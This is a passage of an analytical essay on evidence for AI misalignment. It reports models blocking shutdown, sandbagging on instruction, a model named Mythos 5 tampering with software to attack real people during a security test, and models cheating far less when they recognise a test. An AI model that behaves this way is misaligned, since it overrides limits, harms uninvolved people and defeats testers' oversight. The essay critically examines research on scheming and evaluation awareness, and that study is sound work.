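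Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Emergent misalignment therefore seems to depend partly on what the model learned earlier. Today's models learned from much of the same text, so finding the effect in several of them may be like finding that related sticklebacks in several lakes have lost the same armour. The finding helps predict how the next similar model will behave, but it may not hold for a superhuman system trained in a different way.

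### Scheming models and signing chimpanzees

Much of the most widely reported evidence of bad behaviour by AI comes from scenarios that researchers wrote to bring it out. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compare this research with attempts to teach language to apes. They criticise the claim that AI models already scheme, meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers don't want.

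In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began raising a chimpanzee called Washoe almost as a child and taught her 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Many researchers thought apes were close to mastering language. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed with his trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was mostly repeated demands for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published.

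Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on striking anecdotes in research on scheming. In one often-repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and falsely claimed to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA. People less often mention that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

Some studies also lack a control that would rule out a more ordinary explanation. In one, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. The researchers presented this as a warning that AI could hide its abilities from testers, but a model that was just following instructions would do the same. In another, a model had to finish a set of maths problems and also allow itself to be shut down, and it sometimes blocked the shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless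 story, such as contradictory instructions about which of two desserts to recommend. People would not take wavering between desserts as evidence that the model threatens humanity.

Their remaining complaints are that researchers seldom say in advance what would count as scheming, and that they describe results in terms of beliefs and intentions the experiments don't establish. One paper said that models often know when they are being evaluated, because they could tell transcripts of tests from those of ordinary conversations. But a program can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without knowing whether its own computer is indoors, so sorting transcripts doesn't show that a model knows when it is being evaluated.

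They don't dismiss the whole field. They praise Betley's study for carefully testing when the behaviour spreads to other subjects, and say AI systems could in principle learn to scheme.

One reply is that chimpanzees stayed much the same, while AI models improve every few months. A careful study may appear after its models are obsolete, and a failure that is harmless in one model could be serious in the next. Summerfield and colleagues grant that the comparison fails here and that researchers should sometimes publish early, but they still think the field puts too much weight on speed.

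Another reply is that a model which does harm only when told to is still dangerous. They answer that such a model poses a different order of risk, because people can tell it what to do. That is true, but people in a hurry do give contradictory instructions, or tell a system to finish a job whatever it takes, so these experiments can be useful even if what they reveal isn't scheming.

The complaint about contrived scenarios is also weaker now. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the same institute, the model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, by tampering with software supplied to them, although nobody had written a story to encourage that. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were part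 of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. This is good evidence that a model can act harmfully without a script that leads it to, and the team found similar results with models from other companies. It isn't clear evidence of scheming, since the model may have had no hidden goal beyond finishing the task.

### A dispute over an old prediction

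People can also use language models to check arguments that predate the models. In his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagined an Outcome Pump, a device that makes whatever its user specifies come true. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building tells it to get her as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. He could add a rule against explosions, but then she might fall from a window. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless it includes all of the many things the person values.

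In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4's ability to tell good outcomes from bad ones should make people at MIRI think alignment is easier than they had expected. MIRI's researchers had said it would be hard to build something that does this reliably, in a form people can consult. In a 2017 talk, for instance, MIRI's Nate Soares discussed the enchanted broom in *Fantasia* that floods a room when told to fill a cauldron, and called it a fairly realistic picture of AI. By 2023, anyone could ask GPT-4 whether flooding the room was a good idea, and it would say no. Barnett didn't accuse MIRI's researchers of predicting that AI would fail to understand human values, and he didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about those values.

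Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that critics had misunderstood the essay, which was about how much information has to get into a system's preferences rather than its knowledge. He said that even in 2007 he would have agreed that a superintelligence could predict what people would want done about the burning building. Similarly, a confidence trickster can understand very well what the victims want. On this view, good answers from a language model show that it knows what people want, which Yudkowsky had not disputed.

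Others answered that the models don't merely know what people want. They usually do it, at least when the task is to write something.

The two sides mostly agree about what GPT-4 could do but disagree about what the earlier theory implied. That disagreement is hard to settle because nobody had written down how a model as capable as GPT-4 should behave if the theory were true. Suppose someone is 50% confident that alignment is easy, and thinks GPT-4's helpful behaviour was 90% likely if alignment is easy and 60% likely if it is hard. Seeing that behaviour should raise their confidence to 60%. If they think the behaviour was equally likely either way, their confidence should stay the same. Yudkowsky's position is closer to the second view, since he expects the serious trouble to come from much more capable systems.

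Yudkowsky seems right that a model's knowledge of human values is no evidence against his main argument. Barnett's point about the order of events is stronger. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised the remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Models learned to understand English while they were still far from being able to control the Earth's destiny, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect this understanding so early. Its early arrival gives researchers time to use it in training, which the older arguments mostly didn't allow for.

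One reply to Yudkowsky asked what observation would contradict his theory, and suggested a model that is about as good as a 99th-percentile person at long tasks on a computer, carries out instructions as people intend them, and lets people switch it off or alter it. The July incident suggests that the best models don't yet fully meet that description. Agreeing on a list of such observations before the models exist would do more to settle the dispute than further argument about what somebody meant in 2007. Without such a list, people who expect trouble can always say it will appear at a higher level of ability, much as people who propose shadow microbes can always suggest some other chemistry.

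### When the subject recognises the test

AI models can increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave better as a result, which a microbe in one of Viking's experiments on Mars could not do. More generally, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that pre-release tests indicate a weakening of several properties that let people monitor AI systems.

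Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change how a model behaves. A LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes this distinction. The AI company Anthropic looked inside its model Mythos 5.2 and, in 43% of the transcripts from one set of tests, found evidence that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped something it chose to do. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. As cheema complains, these figures don't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

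*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on Fable 5.2, a model released alongside Mythos 5.2. The model cheated on a task in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when a line in the instructions said that the task was part of a test of its behaviour. The same line barely changed the previous version's rate, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large enough to take seriously.

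Suppose a model cheats 7% of the time when it suspects it is being tested and 34% of the time when it doesn't. If it were suspicious in 95% of tests, testers would see it cheat about 8% of the time. In ordinary use, if it never suspected a test, it would cheat 34% of the time, about four times as often. The 95% is made up, so this only illustrates the problem.

Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution until the test was over. Researchers discovered the higher emissions by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers designed the software to do this, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to.

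A model can also mistake real people for simulated ones, and may then behave worse than it would if it knew they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence of a fault, even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because Mythos 5 reasoned in much the same way when its targets were real. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model may have recognised that it was being tested.

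This reduces one of the main advantages AI researchers have over astrobiologists, which is that they can test each new model and compare it with the last. If stronger models are better at recognising tests, their better results may be partly due to that. Watching models in ordinary use avoids some of this problem, as driving on real roads did for the cars, but it reveals failures only after they happen. Shimi's worry was that with a superhuman system, it might be too late by the time of the first serious failure.
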